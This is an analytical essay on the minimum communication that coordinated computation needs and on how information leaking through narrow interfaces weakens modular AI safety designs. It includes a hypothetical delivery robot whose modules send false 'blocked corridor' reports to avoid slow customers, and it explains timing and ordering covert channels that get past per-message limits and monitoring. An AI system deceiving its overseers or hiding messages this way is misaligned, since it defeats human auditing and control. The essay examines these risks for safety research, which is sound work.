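The variational bound works similarly for clipped units with known noise, because the designer can calculate the divergence for each photograph exactly and that divergence has a maximum. In both cases the lower figure is only an average, and the worst case still depends only on the design.

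## How few bits a coordinated computation needs

A designer who has shown that a layer of hard concepts carries at most 112 bits still needs to know whether that is enough for two modules to pursue one aim together. For some tasks, control theory and communication theory give the exact number of bits needed, which ranges from a fraction of a bit to as many bits as a module's entire input.

| Joint task | Bits through the channel | What both modules need beforehand |
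|---|---|---|
| Keep a quantity in bounds that grows 10% per step | 0.14 per step | The growth rate and a rule for reading the bits |
| Keep a quantity in bounds that doubles each step | Just over 1 per step | The same |
| Start one of 1,000 stored plans | 10 | The plans |
| Check whether two million-bit strings are equal, missing one difference in a million | 20 | Shared random strings |
| Make the same check without any errors | 1 million | Nothing |
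| Find out whether two arbitrary sets drawn from a million items overlap | On the order of a million | Shared random strings do not help |

### Keeping an unstable system in bounds

The data-rate theorem gives the lowest rate at which a sensor can send bits to a separate motor and still keep an unstable system under control. A stick balanced on a fingertip is one such system, because it falls faster the further it leans, so a small error grows unless corrected. The sensor tracks the stick, but only the motor can move it, and the sensor can send the motor only a few bits at each step.

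In the simplest case, the state is a single number x, which becomes a·x + u at the next step, where a is the growth factor and u is the motor's correction. Suppose x lies in an interval of width L, and both the sensor and the motor have this interval stored. The sensor divides the interval into 2ᴿ equal parts and sends the number of the part that contains x, which takes R bits. The motor then applies the correction that moves the middle of that part to zero. Growth stretches the part by a factor of a, so after the step x lies in an interval of width aL/2ᴿ around zero. The interval shrinks if 2ᴿ > a, that is, if R > log₂ a.

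No scheme can work at a lower rate. After T steps the motor has received RT bits, so it has at most 2^(RT) possible series of corrections. Each series brings x to within a zone of width d only if x started in one interval of width d/aᵀ. These intervals must cover the whole starting range, of width L, so 2^(RT)·d/aᵀ must be at least L. For this to hold as T grows, R must be at least log₂ a.

A quantity that doubles each step therefore needs just over 1 bit per step, and one that grows 10% per step needs about 0.14 bits. At rates below one bit per step, the sensor sends a bit only on some steps. Seven steps of 10% growth widen the interval by a factor of 1.95, and one bit halves it, so one bit every seven steps is enough. A quantity that shrinks by itself needs no bits.

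When the state has several components, the requirement is the sum of the log₂ of each growth factor above 1. A system with factors of 2, 1.1 and 0.5 needs about 1.14 bits per step, because the third component decays without control. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for systems subject to random disturbances. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (2013) proves that the information reaching the controller must still be at least this sum when messages pass through a network of relay stations.

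The theorem guarantees only that the state stays bounded, and the bound can be large. Keeping the state within a narrow range takes more bits than the minimum. Suppose a random disturbance can add up to W to the width of the interval at each step. With a growth factor of 1.5 and one bit per step, the width settles at W/(1 − 1.5/2), or 4W. With a growth factor of 1.9, one bit per step still keeps the state bounded, but the width settles at 20W.

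### What the sensor and the motor must share

The scheme works only because the sensor and motor share the growth factor, the starting interval, the rule for dividing it and a common clock before the first bit is sent. Both must also update the interval in the same way after every step, so the sensor must be able to determine the motor's correction. Someone who intercepted the bits without this information would see what looked much like coin flips.

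If the growth factor is uncertain, the motor's errors depend on how far the state is from its target. Suppose x is between 99 and 101. If the growth factor is exactly 2, the next value before any correction lies in a range 4 wide. If the factor could be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the range is 24 wide. *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels* (Okano and Ishii, 2012) derives rate conditions that depend on the size of the uncertainty as well as on the growth factors and the share of lost messages. According to *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018), a finite number of bits can be enough even when the growth factor is random and has no upper limit, if the strategy changes over time.

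Errors in the channel cause more trouble because a motor that misreads one bit corrects in the wrong direction, and the mistake grows until later messages repair it. Sahai and Mitter studied this in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. The channel's ordinary capacity must still be at least log₂ a, but that is no longer sufficient, because the motor's estimates of old messages must also become reliable faster than the error grows. On many noisy channels, even with the best scheme, the probability of a large excursion falls only as a power of its size, so large excursions remain fairly common.

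### What one measured bit can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit that does not depend on the system being linear. They measure control by how much an action reduces the entropy of the system's state, since a controller that holds a system in place has made its state predictable. Their result is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

For each bit of information a controller gathers about a system's state, it can remove at most one additional bit of entropy: ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C). Here ΔH_closed is the entropy the controller can remove after observing the system, ΔH_open is the most it can remove without observing it, and I(X;C) is the information it gathers about the state X.

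A switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without an observation, either action leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller that can see the switch can always turn it off, which removes the whole bit. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, the reading provides 0.53 bits of information about the switch. Flipping the switch whenever the reading is "on" leaves it off 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the controller has also removed 0.53 bits.

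If the controller also had a button that turned the switch off whatever its position, it would need no information. How much information a module needs therefore depends on the available actions. It needs little from its partner if it can force an outcome, but it needs continual updates on the system's state if it can only nudge the system.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the limit to a chaotic system in which every available action lets uncertainty grow. If uncertainty grows by at least 1 bit per step, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step to hold the state within a fixed range, which agrees with the data-rate theorem. They note that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a switch that is always in the wrong position has zero entropy.

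### Tasks that depend on private data

A controller can work with few bits because it only has to track what changes. Other tasks depend on large amounts of data split between two modules. Andrew Yao introduced the standard model for these tasks in 1979, and *Lower Bounds on Testing Functions of Low Fourier Degree* (2012) describes it. Two parties each have an input and want to compute a function of both. The model allows them unlimited computing power and measures a protocol only by the number of bits they exchange on the worst pair of inputs.

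Suppose Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are equal. Without randomness, they must exchange at least n bits, because each of the 2ⁿ possible strings needs its own sequence of messages. If the messages were the same when both had s as when both had a different string t, Alice and Bob would also exchange those messages when she had s and he had t, and they would wrongly conclude that the strings were equal.

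If a small chance of error is allowed, Alice and Bob can check whether their n-bit strings are equal using a constant number of bits, provided they share random bits, as Roughgarden (2015) explains in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*. One way is to share a random string of n bits. Alice counts the 1s that her own string has in the positions where the random string has a 1, and sends one bit for whether the count is odd or even. Bob does the same count on his string and compares the results. If the two strings are equal, the results always match, and if they differ anywhere, the results differ half the time. With 20 random strings, Alice sends 20 bits regardless of n, and Bob misses a difference about once in a million.

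Parties who share no randomness need on the order of log n bits to check whether two n-bit strings are equal, according to *Quadratic and Near-Quadratic Lower Bounds for the CONGEST Model* (2017). For two strings of a million bits, Alice could treat her string as a number, choose a random prime below 2³², and send the prime and the remainder after division, which takes 64 bits. If the strings differ, the difference between the two numbers has at most a million prime factors. There are about 203 million primes below 2³², so the chance that Alice's prime divides the difference and makes the strings look equal is under 0.5%.

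Suppose Alice and Bob each have a calendar with n slots and want to know whether any slot is free in both. This is the set disjointness problem. According to *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021), they must exchange on the order of n bits to solve it, even if they share unlimited random bits and are allowed to be wrong sometimes. Roughly speaking, this is because the answer can depend on a single slot, and a short summary of a calendar contains little information about any one slot.

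The same limit can stop two modules from finding a plan together. Suppose one module has a record of which of 1,000 plans are feasible, and the other has a record of which are desirable. Deciding whether any plan is both feasible and desirable is a disjointness problem, so for some pairs of records the modules must exchange on the order of 1,000 bits.

Many pairs need far fewer bits. If a random half of the plans is feasible, the second module can name a desirable plan in 10 bits and get a yes or no in 1 bit. This takes two attempts on average, or 22 bits. The search gets harder when acceptable plans are rare. If each module accepts only 32 plans, they share about one on average, and sending one module's complete list takes about 200 bits.

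*On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) shows that two parties, each holding a set of at most k items, can check whether their sets overlap by exchanging only on the order of k bits, regardless of how many possible items there are.

A guarantee about the data can reduce the number of bits needed just as much. Suppose one module reads the first half of a list of a million numbers and passes a message to another, which reads the second half. If one number is guaranteed to fill more than half the list, a message of about 40 bits is enough to find it. The first module keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds 1 when the next number matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. It then sends the candidate and the count to the second module, which continues the same way. Roughgarden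 notes that without the guarantee, no algorithm with a small memory can check whether such a number exists.

### Choosing from shared plans

Coordination takes the fewest bits when both modules already store the same options and only one has the information needed to choose. Suppose both store the same 1,000 plans, and each plan fixes the receiver's action for the next 1,000 steps. With eight possible actions at each step, writing out one plan takes 3,000 bits, but sending its position in the list takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. It would still take about 10 bits if each plan had a million steps. Ten yes/no concepts could select any of the plans, and the hard bird layer could carry 11 such choices in a single use.

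Changing plans also takes few bits if it happens rarely. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that events require a new plan. The decision whether to switch has an entropy of 0.08 bits per step, and specifying the new plan adds an average of 0.1 bits per step. The total of 0.18 bits per step is close to what it takes to control a quantity that grows 10% per step.

The list of plans holds 3 million bits, which would fit in fewer than 100,000 weights at 32 bits per weight. The modules receive these bits during training, through weight updates, so a count of the bits that cross the interface while the system runs does not include them. Modules trained together could build up a common list much as agents in signalling games come to share a code.

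Stored plans help only in situations they cover. A plan in neither module's list would have to cross the interface in full, which would take 3,000 bits. Modules can partly avoid this by combining short plans they have stored. Ten choices in a row from a list of 1,000 short plans take 100 bits and allow 10³⁰ different sequences.

Similarly, Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation, so the words only have to point to something in that background and update it. In his example, a skilled Rubik's cube solver faces only a few high-level decisions at a time, such as which face to turn, because practised movements, reflexes and the cube's mechanics do the rest.

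### Ten bits per second

This may explain why people can do complicated things while making few choices per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people make these choices at about 10 bits per second in many kinds of behaviour. They count the different outcomes a person could have produced in the time available, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character supplies only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

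The table shows some of their other estimates.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

These figures span almost a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) reports that speech carries about 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words.

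A more serious objection is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue this in a published comment, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises. They say this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

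Zheng and Meister had anticipated a related objection, that the brain absorbs much visual detail unconsciously. They replied with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which edges covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, a change of only about 2 bits. This reply is about what the brain learns from images, so it doesn't answer the objection about movement.

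Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second describes a person's choices, which result from much more signaling inside the brain. They calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, and that the senses take in about a billion. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how narrow a channel between two parts of a brain could be.

Two capable modules joined by a narrow channel are more like two people on the telephone. At 13 to 39 bits per second, an hour's conversation carries about 47,000 to 140,000 bits, and people plan weddings and run companies by phone. The hard bird layer could carry that much in about 420 to 1,250 uses, and the soft one, at 3,360 bits per use, in 14 to 42. But people can do more with those bits because they share a language and years of common experience. Two networks would need to gain some equivalent from their training to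 do as much with the same number of bits.

### Which features of a task set the requirement

A channel has to carry whatever the receiver needs and can't work out for itself. The number of bits required therefore doesn't depend directly on the size of the modules or the length of the task. It grows with the rate at which unpredictable changes affect the receiver's choices. It also grows when the right choice depends on details scattered across both modules' private data, as in the calendar example. Shared plans, shared randomness, tolerance for occasional errors and actions that work in any situation all reduce it.

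A narrow channel therefore strongly limits some joint computations but hardly limits others. With ten bits per use, two modules cannot reliably compare arbitrary lists of a thousand items in a single exchange, but one can signal to the other which of a thousand familiar actions to take. Over 100 exchanges, the channel passes 1,000 bits, which is enough to compare the lists too.

### Where trained networks depart from the theorems

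The theorems describe the best possible scheme, but training may need a wider channel to find one that works, as it did for Chaabouni and colleagues' agents. Communication complexity also assumes unlimited computing power. Its lower bounds therefore still hold for models with limited computing power, but those models may need more bits than its shortest protocols use.

Most of the other assumptions are wrong in the opposite direction. The limit for disjointness applies to the worst inputs, but a network needs to succeed only on the inputs it receives. Those may be as easy as the case in which half of all plans are feasible. The theory also counts the bits in a message even when the receiving module could infer its content. For example, two modules that receive the same photograph can each derive a plan number from it by the same rule and act together without exchanging any bits.

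The shared random strings in the equality test can be fixed in advance and stored in both modules' weights. This works as well as generating them while the system runs, unless the inputs happen to be ones that the fixed strings fail to distinguish. Joint training could in principle put the same strings, or some other shared summary function, into both modules.

The data-rate theorem assumes linear behaviour, but systems controlled by neural networks rarely behave linearly except near a resting point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* reports that the same formula, applied to a nonlinear system's behaviour near that point, gives the lowest data rate that can hold the system there. The minimum rate is different for keeping the system within a larger region or bringing it back from any starting state.

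Memory also matters, because a module that responds only to its latest few messages has a limited set of corrections and therefore a largest one, as *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* points out. Suppose the largest correction is 10 and the state doubles each step. If a disturbance pushes the state to 11, the best response leaves it at 12, then at 14, and it keeps growing. Many networks process each input separately and keep no memory of earlier ones, so the minimum rate may not be enough for them.

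The theorems also assume that the modules can influence each other only through the channel. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 control problem, two controllers try to bring the same quantity close to zero, and the second sees it only through noise. They can do better than any linear strategy if the first moves the quantity to one of several well-separated values, because the second can tell these values apart despite the noise. The controllers have no message channel, so the quantity itself carries the signal. Two modules that act on the same file, database or physical process could signal in the same way, and a limit on the labelled interface would not restrict that signal.

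## What leakage means for modular designs against hidden optimization

Several proposals for safer AI divide a system into modules and rely on people being able to read, limit or check what passes between them. A narrow channel is not enough for these proposals, because two modules can coordinate using very few bits if training has given them a shared code. Most of the proposals also need the channel's contents to match their labels.

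### What the proposals need from their interfaces

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would produce a learned optimizer. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment contains N situations, and each needs its own policy. Training can spread the budget across all of them, or spend f(x) bits on building a search that adds x bits in whichever situation arises. Each situation then gets

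(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose a search adds 10 bits in each situation but takes 5,000 bits to build. With 100 situations, using those 5,000 bits for tuning instead would add 50 bits to each, so the search isn't worth building. With 10,000 situations, tuning would add only half a bit to each, so the search is much better. A narrow service handles few situations, which is why they suggest that many narrow services may be less likely to produce a learned search than one general system.

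That advantage shrinks if developers then train the services together on the full range of tasks. N is large again for the combined system, and the same formula favours a search that uses several services at once. The suggestion therefore works only if the services are trained separately or their interfaces cannot support a joint search.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a system of task-focused services that together could do whatever a general AI could. He expects the components to remain opaque and would control them at their boundaries, where developers choose what each one receives. Withholding information works even when interfaces leak, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. A translation service that never receives customer records cannot reveal them through any hidden code. A perception module has to receive images, so withholding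 inputs restricts it much less.

Drexler also wants people to monitor the information that flows between components, which requires them to recognise what it contains. He suggests training a network to extract a given kind of information from an opaque representation, but excludes representations that are "adversarially opaque". Information in a private code that two modules learned together could be just as hard to extract, even though nobody designed the code to hide it. Drexler warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for more research on how to avoid it.

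His later essay *The Open Agency Model* argues for "open agencies" in place of opaque, unitary agents. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes this as building more transparent agents out of black-box components. The added transparency must therefore come from how the work is divided and from the messages the components exchange, so a private code in those messages would undermine the design.

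*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the system as a world model that forms theories and an inference engine that answers questions with stated uncertainty. The theories that reach the inference engine must describe the world without steering the answers toward some outcome. The design deliberately leaves out goal-directedness, but according to the proposal, agentic behaviour could still arise in subtle ways.

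*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes a similar division inside systems that do act. A world model predicts the results of actions, and a planner uses those predictions to choose among them. The planner can query the model about one step, a series of steps or a hypothetical change. The survey points out that developers can pair different planners with the same model, which requires the model's predictions to mean the same thing to every planner. It also notes that model-based reinforcement learning usually trains the two together, the condition under which private codes have appeared most clearly.

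*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) makes the planner readable by having a coding agent write it as a separate program file. The agent's instructions forbid any pathfinding outside the explicit world model. But this is only an instruction, so the language model could still work out a route in its activations and then write a planner that arrives at it.

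GRACE, the design in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), has one module decide which actions are permissible and another propose an action from among them. The design is meant to make interactions between the modules auditable. However, both modules receive the same observation, so they could coordinate by a common rule without sending each other anything. The first module may also pass on its reasons, which would help the second learn what is forbidden but make the channel much wider than a list of permitted actions.

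*NormCode* (2025), a language for writing AI plans, makes every step's inputs and outputs traceable and separates the steps that call a language model from those that only move data. The trace shows which values each step received, but not how the step interpreted them. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes making traceable modular circuits a constraint on training, so that a regulator could confirm, for example, that a decision rule complies with anti-discrimination law. If a value named "sports" also encoded gender, a regulator could trace every connection correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

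The combined capabilities of modules matter as well as their messages. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) calculates every goal that a combination of capabilities can reach. For example, a module that reads addresses and a module that sends email could together disclose an address, although neither could alone. The calculation starts from the capabilities that developers list, and a leaking interface adds a capability that isn't on the list.

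Current agents are often less modular than any of these designs and have no single interface to narrow. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that the parts of an agent's world model are usually spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes them hard to inspect.

### A hidden aim in a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its perception module turns camera images into 40 yes/no facts, such as "the corridor is blocked". Its planning module uses these facts to choose one of 32 subgoals, and its action module turns the subgoal into motor commands. The first interface carries at most 40 bits per use, and the second at most 5.

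The developers train all three modules together to maximise deliveries per hour. Some customers take a long time to sign for their parcels, and the perception module learns to report a blocked corridor outside their offices. The planning module then postpones those deliveries. Each decision looks sensible to anyone reading the messages, but the system as a whole is avoiding slow customers.

Joint behaviour like this requires four conditions. Training has to reward it, as the delivery target does here. The channels need enough capacity, though one bit is enough here. The modules need a shared code, so that planning responds to a false "blocked" in a way that helps meet the target. Finally, the developers' tests must fail to reveal it.

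The table matches these conditions to design choices and gives the evidence for each choice from experiments on concept models and the calculations of channel limits.

| Design choice | Condition it acts on | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Training pressure, shared code | One-concept x-ray models trained this way did about as well as the true concept allowed | Bird species error of 24.0%, against 19.9% with joint training |
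| Hard codes | Capacity | At most 1 bit per concept, whatever the encoder learns | 79.5% of birds right, against 82.7% for the best soft model |
| Enforced noise | Capacity | At most 1.66 bits per unit clipped to ±3 with a noise variance of 1 | Enough noise to reach half a bit makes the head misread about 16% of concepts |
| Sparse heads | Undetected use | Keeping only the five largest weights per species changed 0.12% of predictions, against 49–98% in older models | No limit in bits; heads too simple for the task usually increased leakage under joint training |
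| Swapping modules between training runs | Shared code | Heads could not use the scores of encoders that started from different random weights | They could when the encoders shared pretraining, and the models without it were much less accurate |
| Intervention tests | Undetected use | A model with perfect accuracy was right only about a third of the time with true concepts inserted | Needs true labels, and some leaking models pass |

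Independent training is the only choice in the table that removes the incentive. In the robot, the developers would train perception on correct facts and planning on correct facts paired with good subgoals, so nothing would reward perception for reporting a false "blocked". The loss in accuracy depends on how complete the list of facts is. On the bird data with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model was almost 26 points less accurate than a hybrid with unnamed units.

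Independence is also hard to achieve when all the modules start from one pretrained model. If perception, planning and action were three copies of the same language model with different prompts, they would share any associations and stored plans in its weights, even if nobody trained them together. Training each module from a different starting point would avoid this, but pretraining is expensive and most of a module's ability comes from it.

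Hard codes and noise limit the size of a private message but don't remove the reason to send one. Neither limit would stop the robot's code, which needs one bit, or a message that selects one of a thousand stored plans, which needs ten. Hard codes do make private messages easier to detect, because where a fact has a definite true value, perception can send one only by reporting something false. False reports at a few offices would be hard to see in an ordinary accuracy figure, but comparing error rates between offices would show them.

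Swapping modules takes little extra work once they exist. With two training runs, the developers have two versions of each module and can build eight robots from them. If every module relies only on the stated meanings, all eight should perform about equally well. If a robot with mixed modules does much worse than the two originals, that suggests a private code, though the drop could also come from ordinary differences in how the two runs handle unusual inputs. Equal performance is weaker evidence that there is no private code, since both runs may have learned the same one.

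Intervention tests would expose the robot's trick if the developers replaced the reported facts with true ones. Planning would then send the robot to the slow customers, and deliveries per hour would fall. A test of planning alone would find nothing wrong, because a delay is the sensible response to a blocked corridor. The fault is in what perception reports, so the developers have to check those reports against the world.

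Hubinger and colleagues suggest building an explicit search into the system as another way to reduce the training pressure to create one. Drexler makes a similar argument about any external resource. A module that can call an efficient planner during training is unlikely to devote capacity to a planner of its own, and people can see when it makes the call. Neither tested this. Hubinger and colleagues add that if the explicit search uses a learned objective, the training data may not determine that objective in unfamiliar situations.

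Developers who adopt these measures may also fall behind those who don't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that most designs with safety built in either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training the strongest models.

### Timing, order and repeated use

A limit of 40 bits per message covers only the contents of the message. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not send the data to the program's owner. He listed ways the program could leak the data even after the system had blocked all unauthorised access to files.

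Some channels use storage, such as a temporary file that the owner can read. Others use a legitimate output, such as the bill the program has to produce. The amount charged can encode a few bits or tens of bits even if the form of the bill is restricted. The rest are covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program can detect the pattern from how fast the machine responds. Lampson points out that a suitable code makes such a channel reliable for any nonzero effect, however small, although the data rate may be very low.

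Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens instead of what happens. In the robot, perception might send its facts at any point within a window of a tenth of a second. If planning can distinguish arrival times to a hundredth of a second, the timing of each message can carry another 3.3 bits without any change to the facts. At ten messages a second, that is 33 bits per second, enough to choose among a thousand plans three times every second.

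If the perception module can send the 40 facts one at a time in any order, its choice among the 40 factorial possible orders can carry 159 bits, while the facts themselves carry at most 40.

Leakage also adds up over repeated messages. A ten-minute delivery at ten messages a second involves 6,000 messages, which can carry up to 240,000 bits of facts. The 3,000 bits needed to write out a new 1,000-step plan would fit in 75 messages, which take seven and a half seconds to send. A per-message limit is therefore a poor guide to what two modules can do over a whole delivery if both can remember earlier messages.

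Lampson's rules apply fairly directly here. He required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, and extended the same confinement to every program it calls unless the customer trusts that program. His rules would cover any map or log file that planning and action share. Erasing memory also addresses a separate concern of Hubinger and colleagues, who expect memory to favour learned optimizers because a system that saves intermediate results has more time to complete a search. But the robot would also lose useful information, such as what it learned yesterday about a broken lift.

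Lampson's rule for covert channels is that the customer, not the program, decides what goes into them, and the system enforces the decision by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. For the robot, this would mean sending all 40 facts together, in a fixed order, at fixed times. If perception usually needs 20 milliseconds but occasionally needs 100, every message has to wait for 100. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that developers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert ones imposed an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative for a customer who would accept some leakage.

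These problems apply mainly to modules that run as separate programs. A concept layer inside one network passes all its values at once, once per input, so their timing and order can't vary. Lampson also assumed a program whose author wanted the data, whereas a learned module would use a timing channel only if training had rewarded it. Training an ordinary classifier doesn't reward timing, but reinforcement learning on a whole robot could reward timing that helps, because the reward depends on everything the modules do.

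### Leaked information and planning

The delivery robot is a hypothetical example, and the concept models that leaked in experiments did nothing so elaborate. Their layers carried extra information about the answer, other concepts, or irrelevant features such as an object's orientation. A search also needs candidates, predictions of what each would lead to, and scores for comparing them. The concept models classified images, which requires little planning. Hubinger and colleagues use image classifiers as their example of networks that training has optimized but that are not, in general, optimizers themselves.

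Even the robot's behaviour need not involve a search. Perception could have learned to report "blocked" whenever it recognised a certain door because training favoured that response. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the system would be an optimizer only if it compared possible actions against an internal objective. A system that does this and one that doesn't could send the same bit across the same interface, so counting bits is not enough to distinguish them.

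The closest result in concept models comes from Parisini and colleagues, who usually saw extra leakage when a head was too simple for its task and the encoder could take over part of the calculation. Training can therefore move computation across a labelled interface to wherever there is capacity for it. In a planning system, the same pressure might lead the perception module to choose the plan and encode its number in outputs labelled as facts, so that the planning module only looked it up. A log of the planning module's reasoning would then explain very little about why the plan was chosen. This is an extrapolation, since the calculations in those experiments were fixed rules such as "yes if either concept is true".

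Hubinger and colleagues themselves give some reason to doubt that a distributed search would arise easily. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find a complicated mechanism only if the partial versions also help. They argue that it develops parts with few dependencies before parts with many. A search split between modules needs something to propose candidates, something to score them and a code for exchanging candidates and scores, and none of these helps much without the others. A one-way pipeline makes such a search even harder to develop, because the scores have no direct route back to the module proposing candidates. The codes that emerged in signalling games show that joint training can develop two dependent parts at once, but in those games performance improved as soon as sender and receiver agreed on even one symbol.

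Drexler argues that strong optimization leaves components no room for resource-intensive activity that is irrelevant to their task. This is reassuring about aims unrelated to training, but less so about the robot, because avoiding slow customers raises the metric that training rewards.

None of the leakage experiments tested whether training ever spreads a search across a narrow interface, so the question remains open. Hubinger and colleagues presented only theory. They expected that producing a learned optimizer in the systems of 2019 would take an artificial set-up, and that recognising one would be hard without a precise definition of an optimizer. A direct test could use mazes. One module would see the maze and send a few labelled bits per step to a second module, which would move and send a few bits back. Researchers could check whether the messages held candidate routes, whether moving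 the exit changed the messages when the labelled facts stayed the same, and whether blocking the return channel destroyed performance on new mazes but not on familiar ones. Failure only on new mazes would suggest that the modules had been searching together and not just recalling stored routes.

Leakage undermines one argument for modular designs, which is that anyone who reads the labels sees all the information passed between modules. It is much weaker evidence that hidden optimization is likely.

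### What narrow channels still provide

Narrow channels are useful even when they leak, because a complete log of their messages can be kept for years. If people later learn what a code means, they can go back and read it. The robot's 40 facts take 5 bytes per message, so at ten messages per second, a day's log takes about 4.3 megabytes. Logging a layer of 4,000 32-bit numbers at the same rate would take about 13.8 gigabytes a day.

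*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should be able to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy and attribute responsibility, and that agent frameworks should protect the records against tampering. A narrow interface makes it easier for developers to check the reconstruction by feeding the recorded facts to the planning module again, from the same starting state and with the same random numbers. If the module chooses a different subgoal, something other than the recorded facts must have influenced it, such as the time a message arrived or a file that another module had changed. A matching replay does not rule out a message hidden in the facts, because the recording contains that too.

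Replay also makes correction easier to study. Developers can change one fact in an old recording, such as "blocked" to "clear", and see whether the robot would have gone to the door. With 4,000 unnamed numbers, they would first have to find out which ones represent the corridor. Drexler adds that an observer can learn a lot from which services a component uses. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to request recipes and delivery times, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins would stand out, even if nobody could read the rest of its messages.
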